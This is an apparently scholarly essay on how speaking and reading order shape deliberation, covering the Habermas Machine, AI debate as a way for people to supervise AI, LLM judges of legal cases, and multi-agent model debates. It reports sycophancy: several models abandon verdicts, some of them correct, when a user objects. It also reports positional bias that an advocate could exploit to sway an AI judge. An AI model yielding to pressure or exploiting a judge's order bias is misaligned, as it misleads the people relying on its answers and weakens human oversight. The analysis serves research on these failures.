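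Each participant first writes a paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the best drafts to the participants, who rank them themselves. They then criticize the winner. The system writes new drafts using the original opinions, the winning statement and the criticisms, and the participants rank these too. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

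*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were less divided afterwards. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also relays an objection from the scholar Volpe, who argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, which on Habermas's own view need not aim at consensus.

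The procedure's opening round has no speaking order, because everyone writes their opinion before reading anyone else's. The language model still receives the opinions as a list, and participants still read the drafts in some order before ranking them. Counting the rankings in a different order would not change the result.

I think the choice of the first winning draft matters most, because all the criticism concerns that draft and the revision builds on it. Suppose one draft about kidneys begins with patients' children and another, almost as popular, begins with the waiting list. If the first wins by one vote, everybody spends the next stage discussing how much weight children should get. People who cared about the waiting list can object that the draft neglects it, but they are correcting someone else's starting point. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) says the machine doesn't inform participants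 and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. The draft is therefore their main source of new considerations during the procedure.

The criticism stage also changes how much weight different views get. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements represented majorities and minorities in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minorities more than their share. The outcome therefore depends on which opinions are in the minority position when the first draft appears, though this isn't an order effect. A group that began from the other draft might have different critics, and the revised statement might then favour their views instead.

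The experiments that Tessler and colleagues summarize compare the machine with human mediators, revised statements with first ones, and the full system with versions that lack some of its parts. None of these comparisons varies the order of the inputs. Researchers could test part of the effect of order with existing data, because the questions and the participants' opinions are public. They could give a system of this kind the same opinions in several orders, repeat each order a few times to measure random variation, and see how often a different statement wins. To test the effect of the first draft, they would need new participants. Half of the groups could criticize the winning draft and half the runner-up, and the researchers could then check whether the revised statements recommend the same thing.

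## Experiments in which a judge hears two sides

In the Habermas Machine, the people who write the opinions also choose the final statement, whereas the judge of a debate takes no part in the argument. Order is easier to study with judges, because an experimenter can give different judges the same arguments in different sequences. Judges also usually decide only after both sides have finished, so if their decisions differ between sequences, that is path dependence, which most of the trolley experiments could not test.

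### Debate as a way to supervise AI

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A judge who can't check a long answer about a drug trial might still be able to follow two AI systems arguing about it. The developer rewards whichever system the judge picks, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, honest argument should be the best way to win. But Liu and colleagues point out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognizes it as a flaw.

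Some evidence suggests that debate helps. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. After a debate between two AI systems, the judges were right 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2%. After a conversation with a single AI adviser, who argued for the right answer half of the time, they were right 60.0% of the time, down from 61.4%. Hearing only one side was especially harmful when the adviser was wrong and the judge had started out right. Judges kept the right answer in only 49% of those sessions.

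If the verdict also depends on who speaks first, the developer rewards speaking position as well as honesty. Let $t$ be the advantage of arguing for the truth and $f$ the advantage of speaking first, both in percentage points. In a simple model, the judge's accuracy is

$$50 + t + f \ \text{ when the true side speaks first,} \qquad 50 + t - f \ \text{ when it speaks second.}$$

When $f$ is larger than $t$, an honest debater who speaks second loses more often than it wins. Choosing the first speaker by coin toss would still give honest debaters an average advantage of $t$, so training might still work, though it would need more debates. The coin toss would not help someone deciding whether to believe a single verdict.

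### Human judges and detective stories

Liu and colleagues recruited 369 people online, and each judged one debate about a detective story. Judges got a 50-cent bonus for naming the real culprit. They had to open the six speeches in order but could reread earlier ones. In most of the debates, one side used rhetorical techniques meant to exploit biases in human judgment. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average.

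The judges were much more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first.

| | True side first | True side second |
|---|---|---|
| All debates | 63% correct (179 judges) | 41% correct (190 judges) |
| Debates without rhetorical manipulation | 75% correct (32 judges) | 32% correct (40 judges) |

Taken at face value, the figures for all debates give $t = 2$ and $f = 11$, so speaking first helped a debater more than five times as much as being right. It also helped slightly more than the rhetorical techniques, which Liu and colleagues measured on the same scale.

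However, each story used only one speaking order, so differences between the stories could also explain the gap. Among judges who explained their choice, accuracy varied a lot from story to story.

| Story | Who spoke first | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | True side | 72% |
| Diamond necklace | True side | 66% |
| Stolen trophy | False side | 51% |
| Missing briefcase | False side | 29% |

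The first two stories may have had better clues. In the necklace story, the thief's high heels left marks in the carpet. Judges who relied on physical evidence in that story were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. Of the 56 judges who mainly relied on physical evidence in any story, 53 had read about the quarterback or the necklace.

Liu and colleagues write that they avoided this kind of confounding by having the true side speak first in half of the stories. I don't think that is enough with only four stories, because the two halves may differ in difficulty. Their statistical test finds a difference far too large to be chance, but it treats the judges as independent, even though order varied only between stories. If order had no effect and were assigned to the stories at random, the true side would go first in the two easiest stories one time in six.

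Language models that judged the same debates provide some evidence against this explanation. On the four debates without manipulation, six models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second. If the quarterback and necklace stories were easier for everyone, the models should have done better on them than on the other two. But 12 verdicts for each order is a very small sample, and the models may have favoured the last speaker or missed clues that people noticed.

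A better test would be easy to run with the existing speeches. Liu and colleagues had each side reply to a fixed outline of its opponent's case instead of the opponent's actual words, so most speeches would still make sense in the reverse order. Half of the judges for each story could read the true side first. This would measure only the effect of reading order. In a live debate, the second speaker can also adapt to what the first has said, which may be an advantage.

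Judges who chose one of the top two levels on a seven-point confidence scale were right less than half the time, so a developer couldn't deal with the problem by keeping only the verdicts that judges felt sure about.

### Language models as judges of legal disputes

A researcher can show a language model the same debate in both orders, which avoids the problem with the detective stories. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, did this with 15 court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose cases in which the appeal judges had disagreed, so that competent experts could defend either outcome.

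Suttle and Lillis had a language model act as judge. It read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, then named the winner. Other language models had written the arguments. The study tested 20 set-ups, several of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. For the order test, Suttle and Lillis took the trials in which their most persuasive advocate faced their least persuasive one and swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. The swap changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the set-up.

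These reversals can come from a consistent preference for one position or from general instability. Suttle and Lillis report the reversal rate and how often the first party won. From these figures we can calculate how often each model picked whichever party came first in both orders, and how often it picked whichever came second in both.

| Model | Winner changed | Picked the first party both times | Picked the second party both times |
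|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with thinking | 22% | 2% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, with thinking | 31% | 23% | 8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 3% | 32% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 30% | 28% |

Mistral Small has a strong positional bias, since nearly all of its reversals favour whichever party comes second. GPT-5 nano has almost no positional bias, but it is the least stable judge in the study. It changed its verdict in 58% of trials, which, with roughly a hundred trials per model, is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected if it had tossed a coin. Measured only by how often the first party won, GPT-5 nano would seem as fair as Gemini.

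According to the paper's figures, seven of the 20 set-ups had a clear positional bias, five towards the second party and two towards the first. The paper's text counts an eighth, a Gemini model, but that model chose the first party only 51% of the time. So neither position is generally better, and an advocate would need to know which model was judging before trying to exploit the bias.

It is harder to tell how many of the other reversals come from order, because Suttle and Lillis did not repeat trials with the order unchanged. They did ask each model to decide the cases several times without any arguments, and models gave their usual verdict between 71% and 97% of the time. They conclude that in almost all set-ups, swapping the order changed verdicts much more than this background variation did.

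For some models, that conclusion seems too strong. With the smaller of its two thinking budgets, Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from its usual verdict 11% of the time without arguments, so two runs could differ up to 20% of the time. Only 11% of its verdicts changed after the swap, so order may have had no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger budget, gave its usual verdict 97% of the time, so two runs would differ at most 6% of the time. Since 18% of its verdicts changed after the swap, order probably did matter for it. Both comparisons are rough, because reading arguments could make a model's verdicts more or less stable. A consistent preference for one position is easier to interpret, since random variation alone would favour both positions about equally.

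The swap might have changed more verdicts if the advocates had been evenly matched. Suttle and Lillis chose the pair with the largest difference in persuasiveness because a much better argument should win from either position. If a developer asked two equally capable systems to debate a difficult question, the contest would be closer.

On the same cases, the large commercial models reversed their verdicts 11 to 18% of the time, and the small ones 22 to 58%. More reasoning did not reliably help. It lowered GPT-5 nano's rate from 58% to 31%, but GPT-5.1 reversed its verdict slightly more often at medium effort (17%) than at low effort (14%).

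Another experiment in the same paper tested how an early decision affects a judge's response to a later argument. A model first decided a case without arguments. Suttle and Lillis then gave it an argument for the other party, either with its earlier decision in view or as a fresh question. GPT-5.1 at low effort changed sides in 6% of trials with the earlier decision in view and 19% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget showed the opposite pattern, changing sides in 55% of trials with the decision in view and 11% without it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to a tendency to agree with the user, who seems to be objecting to the first answer. Asking a model for a provisional verdict halfway through a debate could therefore make it either less likely or much more likely to change sides.

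### Smaller effects on news stories and moral vignettes

Speaking order mattered much less in a system for detecting false news. In *Debate-to-Detect*, Han, Zheng and Tang (2025) used GPT-4o to play four debaters who argue that a story is real, four who argue that it is fake, and a panel of judges. One judge writes a neutral summary of the debate. Five others each score one quality, such as factual accuracy or clarity, by dividing seven points between the two sides. The side with more points wins.

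Han and colleagues reversed which side opened the debate for 100 fake and 100 real stories. The verdict changed for seven fake stories and five real ones, or 6% overall. In every case, the score moved by no more than five points out of 35, so these were fairly close decisions.

Even that 6% may have little to do with speaking order. The debaters' replies are partly random, so running the same debate twice would produce different speeches. Han and colleagues did not report such a rerun, but in one version they kept the speaking order and renamed the two sides from "Affirmative" and "Negative" to "Supporter" and "Skeptic". This changed nine of 200 verdicts, compared with 12 when they changed the speaking order. The difference could easily be chance.

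Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied how 11 language models respond when a user disagrees with them. In one part of the study, the models judged whether the action in a short first-person account was morally wrong or acceptable, such as pouring water on someone's open wound to clean it. A scripted user then objected. The study did not include a debate, and its order checks only changed which of the two verdicts the question listed first.

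On the opening question, models favoured the first-listed verdict by about two percentage points. In 83% of model-account pairs, the model gave the same verdict in all 33 repetitions, including the 12 that listed the verdicts in the opposite order. GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the study, showed no effect in its order checks.

GPT-5 mini was the exception. After the user's objection, it favoured the first-listed verdict by 15.8 points in free replies, but the last-listed verdict by 23.3 points in yes-or-no answers and by 12.9 points when choosing between lettered options. Correcting its yes-or-no answers for the bias measured in free replies would have made the bias worse.

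### Why these results don't form a trend

The studies differ in too many ways to conclude that order affects people badly, older models somewhat less, and the newest models hardly at all.

| Study | Judge | What changed position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | People | The true and false sides, in different stories | 22-point difference in accuracy |
| Suttle and Lillis | 20 set-ups of language models | Two parties with their finished arguments | 11 to 58% of verdicts changed |
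| Han and colleagues | GPT-4o | The side that opens a new debate | 6% of verdicts changed |
| Huang and Zhang | 11 language models | Two possible verdicts in the question | Mostly small, up to 23 points for one model |

The measures are not comparable, because an average preference or a gap between groups can be much smaller than the reversal rate. In Huang and Zhang's study, however, the average preference was two points, and the repeated answers suggest that there were few reversals.

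Case difficulty probably explains part of the contrast between the legal and news studies. Han and colleagues' debate system classified about 82% of stories correctly, so many were presumably clear cases, whereas Suttle and Lillis chose disputes that had divided professional judges. GPT-4o changed fewer of its verdicts than any of the newer models that judged the legal cases, so the contrast does not seem to come mainly from older models being less stable.

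The best evidence that models differ comes from the legal study, where all of them judged the same material and the large commercial ones were more stable.

### From known answers to questions of value

A researcher can estimate both $t$ and $f$ when the correct answer is known, but only the effect of position when the question is one of value. Suppose 60% of judges support priority for parents when the case for it comes first, and 40% do when it comes second. Speaking first then raises support ten percentage points above the 50% average, but that average doesn't show whether the better arguments persuaded the judges.

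Measuring a reversal rate doesn't require knowing the right answer, so Suttle and Lillis could do it for cases that had divided the courts. This makes their study more relevant to values than the detective stories, although legal cases also involve statutes and precedents that limit what a judge can reasonably decide. The study shows that changing the order of finished arguments can change a model's verdict on a question that experts dispute, but it doesn't show how often this would happen when people judge questions of value.

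A judge can have a low reversal rate and still judge badly. One who ignores every argument and always supports parents would never change a verdict when the order changed. Researchers would notice a judge who ignored the arguments on detective stories, because that judge would do no better than chance, but on the kidney question the same judge could look just like someone who had weighed both sides carefully and reached a firm view. Researchers can partly check for this by varying the quality of the arguments, as Suttle and Lillis did, to see whether better ones win more often.

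It is also unclear whether order effects would be the same size on moral questions as on factual ones. Order might matter more in moral debates, because they have nothing quite like the heel marks in the carpet, which could settle the matter whenever they come up. But it might matter less because many people already have some view on whether parents should come first, whereas judges of a detective story have no earlier opinion about the suspects. People with existing opinions can still change their minds, though. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges selected for their views on COVID-19 changed their answers in about a quarter of debates.

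Huang and Zhang directly compare moral and factual questions, though they test the effect of a user's disagreement rather than of order. They gave six of the models arithmetic problems as well as the moral accounts. When the user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 65 percentage points more often on moral accounts it had been unsure about, but only about four points more often on arithmetic problems where it had been similarly unsure. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answers to most of the arithmetic problems, while its verdicts on the moral accounts moved by only 13 points on average. Someone who had tested only arithmetic would have underestimated how much GPT-5 mini changes its moral verdicts and overestimated how much Haiku does. The same could be true of order effects, so a judge's stability on detective stories or news is weak evidence of how it would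 handle questions about values.

The arithmetic problems also show why a changed answer is hard to interpret without a known solution. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers much more readily than correct ones. Haiku mostly switched without showing new work, and when given the same contrary opinion, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. On a moral question, a researcher would see both models change their verdicts but could not check which had improved its answer.

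## Experiments in which language models deliberate together

When several language models deliberate as a group, each reads the others' statements before speaking again. The order of statements can therefore change what the models argue, and not only how much weight a judge gives to finished arguments. In most of the experiments below, the models have to agree or vote, but some groups leave the final decision to a judge, as do 39.1% of the designs in the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026).

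### Answering at once or in turn

In a simultaneous protocol, the models all answer independently, then read one another's answers and answer again. In a sequential protocol, they answer one at a time, each after reading everything said so far. Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen compared the two in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, using posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models could blame the writer, the other party, both or nobody, or ask for more information.

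One simultaneous debate was about a 17-year-old who refused to spend time with a half-sister and niece his family had just discovered. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both blamed him in their separate answers, so the debate ended after one round.

In one sequential debate, the models discussed a man who didn't want to spend his savings on a Disneyland trip that his girlfriend considered a dealbreaker. Gemini 2.0 Flash spoke first and blamed the girlfriend. Claude said that nobody was at fault, and GPT, having read both answers, agreed with Claude. Gemini kept its verdict in the second round, blamed both people in the third, and agreed with the others in the fourth. GPT might have answered differently if it had gone first, since it blamed only the other party about 76% of the time when the researchers asked it about all the dilemmas on its own.

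### How the first speaker changes a moral verdict

Sachdeva and van Nuenen started with 3,272 posts and kept the 1,000 on which Reddit users disagreed most. They ran more than 30,000 debates, about half of them involving open-source models. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. They told the models to prioritize the correct verdict and not to switch just to reach consensus.

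| How GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered | Debates that ended in the first round |
|---|---|
| Simultaneously | 66.1% |
| Claude first, then GPT | Nearly 90% |
| GPT first, then Claude | 40% |

When GPT and Claude gave their first verdicts simultaneously, and so could not influence each other, they disagreed on 34% of the dilemmas. Assuming they would have disagreed equally often when GPT spoke second, GPT seems to have adopted Claude's verdict in roughly 70% of those cases. In the simultaneous debates, GPT changed its verdict in only about 9% of the cases where the two began by disagreeing. GPT adopted Claude's verdict much more readily when it had not already given its own.

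The 40% figure is harder to explain. If Claude had ignored GPT, the two should have agreed about 66% of the time. Perhaps reading GPT's reasons led Claude to look for what they left out. The instructions also differed slightly, since only the sequential version told each model when it would speak, and such small changes can matter. For example, Gemini blamed only the other party in about 27% of dilemmas when it worked alone, but in about half of them in the opening round of a simultaneous debate, before it had read anyone else's answer.

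A debate stops at the first agreement, so later rounds cannot weaken an early influence. When GPT adopts Claude's verdict straight away, Claude never receives the objection that GPT might have made. Order also affected the verdicts of groups of three. They blamed only the other party in more than 70% of dilemmas when GPT spoke first and Claude last, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

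Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, so a different verdict on a single dilemma could be due to chance. The averages over 1,000 dilemmas are much more reliable. The three models are now old, and none of them reasons at length before answering, so debates between current models from the same companies might give very different results.

### Inertia and conformity

To separate these influences, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that gives every possible verdict $v$ a score:

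$$\text{score}(v) = \theta_v + \phi_v + \alpha\, r_v + \gamma_{\text{prev}}\, n_v^{\text{prev}} + \gamma_{\text{within}}\, n_v^{\text{within}}.$$

A higher score makes the verdict more likely. $\theta_v$ is the language model's general tendency to give the verdict, and $\phi_v$ is how well the verdict suits the dilemma. The term $r_v$ is 1 if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so $\alpha$ measures inertia. The two $n$ terms count how often other models have given the verdict in earlier rounds and so far in the current round, and the $\gamma$ terms measure conformity to the other models.

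The table converts these into odds ratios. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds of a verdict, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

| | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds | Conformity within the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |

In a dilemma where each model would otherwise have a 20% chance of saying that nobody is at fault, the chance rises to about 70% for GPT and 57% for Gemini if one earlier speaker in the round has said so, but hardly changes for Claude.

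The exact ratios depend on the choice of statistical model. GPT's within-round ratio falls from about 9 to 6 if each debate can have its own leaning towards certain verdicts. A version that fits the data better allows inertia and conformity to reinforce each other. In that version, Claude is slightly less likely to give a verdict that another model has just stated, unless Claude gave the same verdict in the previous round. This fits the 40% figure better than a ratio of 1.03 does. In both versions, GPT remains the most conformist of the three within a round, and Claude the least.

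DeepSeek-V3.2 revised its verdicts about as rarely as GPT in simultaneous debates. But when models took turns, DeepSeek's odds of choosing a verdict roughly halved if another model had already stated it in the same round. Developers therefore can't use how rarely a model revises its verdicts in simultaneous debates to predict how it will respond to earlier speakers when models take turns.

Order might change the values that models appeal to as well as their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another language model label each explanation with up to five of 48 values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. They measured the overlap between two explanations as the number of values they shared divided by the number of distinct values that appeared in either. For GPT and Claude in simultaneous debates, this overlap averaged 0.48 when they agreed on the verdict and 0.32 when they disagreed. It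 rose from 0.35 to 0.45 in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, but only from 0.29 to 0.30 in debates that never reached agreement.

Sequential debates showed a similar link, so an order that changes the verdict probably also changes the values the group cites. But the values may not have persuaded any of the models, because a model that adopts another's verdict still has to justify it, and the easiest way is to reuse the reasons it has just read.

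### Why influence moves more than accuracy

Xu and colleagues ran their four-round debates with ten pairings of models and 798 exam questions from four benchmarks. Each debate was between one strong model and two copies of a weaker one.

| | Strong model first | Strong model last |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's answer prevailed, when the two sides initially differed and one side won | 79.84% | 58.83% |
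| Team's final answer was correct, on all questions | 68.78% | 66.43% |

Influence fell by 21 percentage points when the strong model spoke last, but accuracy fell by only about two. This is partly because the influence figures cover only about 45% of the questions, so the 21-point drop amounts to a change on about 9.5% of all questions.

Even there, the switch often makes no difference to accuracy, because both answers may be wrong, and sometimes the weaker models are right. If we ignore changes on the other questions, then

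$$\text{change in accuracy} \approx 0.45 \times 0.21 \times (s - w),$$

where $s$ and $w$ are how often the strong and the weak side are right on the questions that switch. The reported change in accuracy implies a difference of about 25 percentage points between them. For example, the strong side might be right 45% of the time and the weak side 20%, with both wrong on the remaining 35%.

Questions of value have no answer key, so we can't check which of these switches matter. If a protocol decided which patients should get priority for a kidney, order could change its decision on 9.5% of questions, or more if switches in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. A developer who tested the same protocol on exam questions might see a two-point loss of accuracy and conclude that order hardly matters.

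The order effect was also larger when the models were closer in ability. Xu and colleagues estimate that the influence lost by speaking last shrinks by about 0.39 percentage points for every extra point of difference in the models' solo accuracy. The average difference was 21 points. If the trend held for equally capable models, the loss would be about 29 percentage points, although none of the average differences between the paired models was that small. Equal ability may be more relevant to deliberation about values, where participants are often supposed to have an equal say.

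Even on exam questions, it isn't obvious how much influence each model should have. The team was more accurate than the strong model alone (62.32%) in both speaking orders, so the weaker models contributed something. Xu and colleagues also gave the models personalities. When the strong model spoke last, telling it to be disagreeable raised its influence to 68.38% and the team's accuracy to 68.08%. Telling the weaker models to be agreeable as well raised the strong model's influence to 71.43% but lowered the team's accuracy to 67.23%. On a moral question, with no answer key to check against, nobody could have noticed that the extra influence had stopped helping.

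### Where the first-speaker advantage comes from

The orders that Xu and colleagues compared are more alike than they look. S stands for the strong model, and W₁ and W₂ stand for the two weaker ones.

- Strong first: S, W₁, W₂, S, W₁, W₂, and so on
- Strong last: W₁, W₂, S, W₁, W₂, S, and so on

After the opening turns, each model speaks immediately after the same predecessor in both orders. The orders differ mainly in which model speaks first and which gives the last answer before the vote. Most of the 21-point gap therefore probably comes from the first few statements. Only the first model answers independently, and the others respond to its answer before giving their own.

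However, a strong model that speaks last in the first round also faces two opponents, which are copies of one model and may already agree, so some of the effect could come from being outnumbered. Debates between two models avoid this problem. GPT still adopted Claude's verdicts in these debates when Claude spoke first, so at least some models defer without a majority against them.

All the models had heard one another several times before they voted, and a pilot study by Xu and colleagues suggested that agreement and accuracy had largely stopped changing by the fourth round. The effect of the first few statements therefore lasted through the whole debate, which makes this a case of path dependence.

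### When order effects fade

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*. They had copies of the small model Llama 3.2 play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American, who gave opening statements, debated for ten rounds and gave closing remarks. Another model, Mistral 7B, scored every statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with a policy or claim.

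Bandaru and colleagues tried all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral character. Order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in debates about abortion, climate change and guns, mostly in the opening statements and early rounds. All three characters leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral character had started.

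Ten rounds of discussion may not be enough to correct the influence of the first speaker. Bandaru and colleagues give no estimate of the difference that remained at the end, and another of their experiments suggests a less encouraging explanation for why the influence faded. Announcing that the debate was about to close produced a larger shift in the final statements. The Republican character in particular moved away from its opening position and, on most topics, towards the Democrat. The researchers think the models were returning to attitudes from their training. If so, the fading could come partly from a leaning that the three characters shared, since all of them ran on the same model.

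Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested whether groups of models reach the consensus that a classical theory predicts. In that theory, people repeatedly average their own opinion with their neighbours', so the group settles on a weighted average of its starting opinions. The models usually reached a consensus, but it depended strongly on the topic and the models' own biases, and very little on their starting opinions.

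A group of language models whose training pulls it to one answer, whatever anyone says, could appear almost unaffected by the order of arguments, much like a judge who ignores them all. Researchers could check for this by varying the quality of the arguments as well as their order.

Differences in protocol may also explain why the effect faded here but lasted among Xu's teams. The partisan characters had instructions to hold a political position and win over the neutral character, so they couldn't simply adopt the first speaker's view, as a model can with an exam answer.

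### Why the last viewpoint can also win

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found an advantage for the answer shown last. They had copies of a model answer a question independently, then showed them the answers in different sequences and asked them to reconsider. Because the first answers could not influence one another, this initially tests reading order rather than speaking order.

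One experiment used 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers to each of three logic puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, solved on some attempts but not others. The table shows how often the debate then produced the correct answer in 50 trials of each sequence.

| Puzzle | Correct answers first | Alternating | Incorrect answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in order of age | 0% | 56% | 94% |
| Fruits in order of price | 4% | 44% | 100% |
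| Books on a shelf | 2% | 14% | 78% |

The model had the same kinds of argument in equal numbers each time, and reordering them alone changed the outcome almost completely. Adding ten incorrect answers after 40 correct ones reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to between 20% and 52%.

The effect was smaller in other models. In teams of ten, putting the correct answers last raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on logic questions from 41.2% to 64.0%, but raised GPT-4o-mini's only from 87.2% to 90.4%. It made no difference for a larger Qwen model that was already right 94% of the time. The better models had less room to improve, which partly explains the contrast.

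These results are compatible with a first-speaker advantage. The second speaker in a sequential debate has read only one other answer, so there is no reading order yet. If this speaker adopts the first answer, the third speaker reads two statements supporting it, the more recent of which repeats the first.

A made-up example shows how both effects can operate at once. The first speaker says A, and the other two would each have said B on their own. The second adopts A 60% of the time, which gives A a majority. If the second says B instead, the third reads A and then B, and chooses B, the more recent answer, 80% of the time. A still wins 68% of the debates (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20), even though the third speaker strongly favours the latest answer.

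The distinction removes the apparent contradiction, but nobody has shown that it explains the size of either effect. The two studies used different models and questions, and small teams may behave differently from a model reading 80 answers. Researchers could test both effects on the same models by running a live debate in two orders, then showing the finished statements to new copies of those models in two orders.

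The first speaker does not always have the advantage in a live discussion. Kikuta (2026), in *AI Tour Meeting*, had three copies of Qwen3.5-9B plan a sightseeing trip while playing characters with different wishes. Each set of characters met three times, so that every character took every speaking position. When the characters' preferences conflicted, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers more often than proposals from the first. When their preferences were aligned, there was no clear difference.

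Kikuta suggests that later speakers had learned from earlier proposals and votes what the others would accept. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others what they wanted. Planning a trip together is more like many value questions than an exam is, because there is no correct answer and people have to accommodate one another. But the speaker whose proposal is accepted may not have had the most influence on the plan, because the third speaker's proposal may keep most of what the first one suggested. Kikuta did not measure how much of each early proposal survived.

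### What models can show about people

Xu and colleagues compare their result to earlier research on human teams, which found that the first person to advocate an answer can have a large influence. The similarity is a reason to test order in human groups, but the causes may differ. A junior employee may keep quiet after the boss has spoken to protect their career. A model has no career, but it could still imitate that deference because it learned from text written by people who defer to one another.

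In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared models with people. They analysed 697 groups of four people, who discussed 107 controversial topics and gave private opinions before and after. Each person exchanged messages with the other three, one at a time. The researchers then built a "digital twin" of each participant from their demographics, first opinion and reasons, and had the twins hold the discussion instead.

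The groups of twins converged much more strongly than the human groups and were too sensitive to what their peers said. Training three of the models on the human conversations reduced the excess, but the twins still didn't change their opinions the way the people had. An experiment with such twins could therefore exaggerate how far later speakers follow the first. It could also underestimate lasting order effects if the whole group moves towards the model's leaning.

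Models can also hold their initial preferences too firmly. In the simulations in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), deliberation seldom changed those preferences substantially, partly because the models' personas kept them stable. Groups without a leader sometimes reached different outcomes under majority rule, the median and unanimity even though no one had changed their mind. Speaking order could hardly matter in such a group, but that would be because of how the researchers had set up the personas.

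Experiments with models are still useful for deciding what to test on people. Researchers can run the same group in all six orders with no memory of the previous runs, which is impossible with a citizens' assembly, and then spend their money on the human experiments where order mattered most for the models. A first test on people might already be possible with the human conversations that Chuang and colleagues collected, because the records show whom each participant talked to first and last. If partners met in random order, researchers could check whether the first or the last partner moved people's opinions more.

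When a developer uses models to deliberate on people's behalf, the models' order effects matter whether or not humans share them, because they directly affect the result. Suppose a developer builds a twin of Ines and has it speak second in a discussion about kidneys. A twin running on GPT-4.1 would tend to adopt the previous speaker's verdict, while one running on DeepSeek-V3.2 would tend to avoid it. The developer could get opposite answers from the two twins without learning anything about how Ines would have responded.

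## Procedures designed to remove or limit order effects

A developer can restart Ines's twin to run it with the considerations in both orders and combine the results, or build the twin on a language model whose output doesn't depend on the order of a list. Ines can hear the considerations for the first time only once, so procedures for people need other protections against order effects.

### Averaging over every order

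Any procedure $f$ with a numerical output becomes order-invariant if someone runs it in every possible order and averages the results:

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} f(x_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x_{\pi(n)}).$$

The sum includes each permutation $\pi$ once, so shuffling the inputs only rearranges its terms and leaves $F$ the same. Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018), in *Janossy Pooling*, use this formula to build order-invariant neural networks out of order-sensitive ones, and they call the full sum intractable. Three considerations need 6 runs, but ten need 3,628,800, which would take 42 days at one second per run. Eleven would take 462 days.

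The average can also be hard to interpret. Suppose that 70% of a panel would support priority for parents after hearing about the children first, and 30% would after hearing about the waiting list first. Then $F$ is 50%. A developer who saw only that number would think the panel was evenly split, although each order would produce a clear majority, one for priority and one against it. A panel with 50% support in both orders would have the same $F$. Reporting the result for each order alongside the average would distinguish the two panels.

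Someone also has to decide whether to average the levels of support or give each order one vote for its majority. Both rules are order-invariant, but they can give opposite results. Suppose there are three considerations, and support for a policy is 90% in two of the six possible orders and 40% in the other four. Average support is about 57%, so the policy passes under the first rule. Under the second, it loses by four votes to two.

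### Sampling a few orders

A method that takes less work is to average over a random sample of orders. Suppose there are ten considerations, and support is 70% in half of the 3,628,800 orders and 30% in the other half. The average of 16 random orders will typically miss the true average by about 5 percentage points, and the average of 100 by about 2. Errors of this size are acceptable for many purposes, but not for deciding whether the panel's support is above or below 50%.

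Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, prove a general version of this. Under certain conditions, the number of runs needed for exact invariance grows in proportion to the number of orders, while the number needed for approximate invariance grows only with the logarithm of the number of orders. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 15. The theorem doesn't imply that 15 runs are enough, because the number needed also depends on how close the approximation must be.

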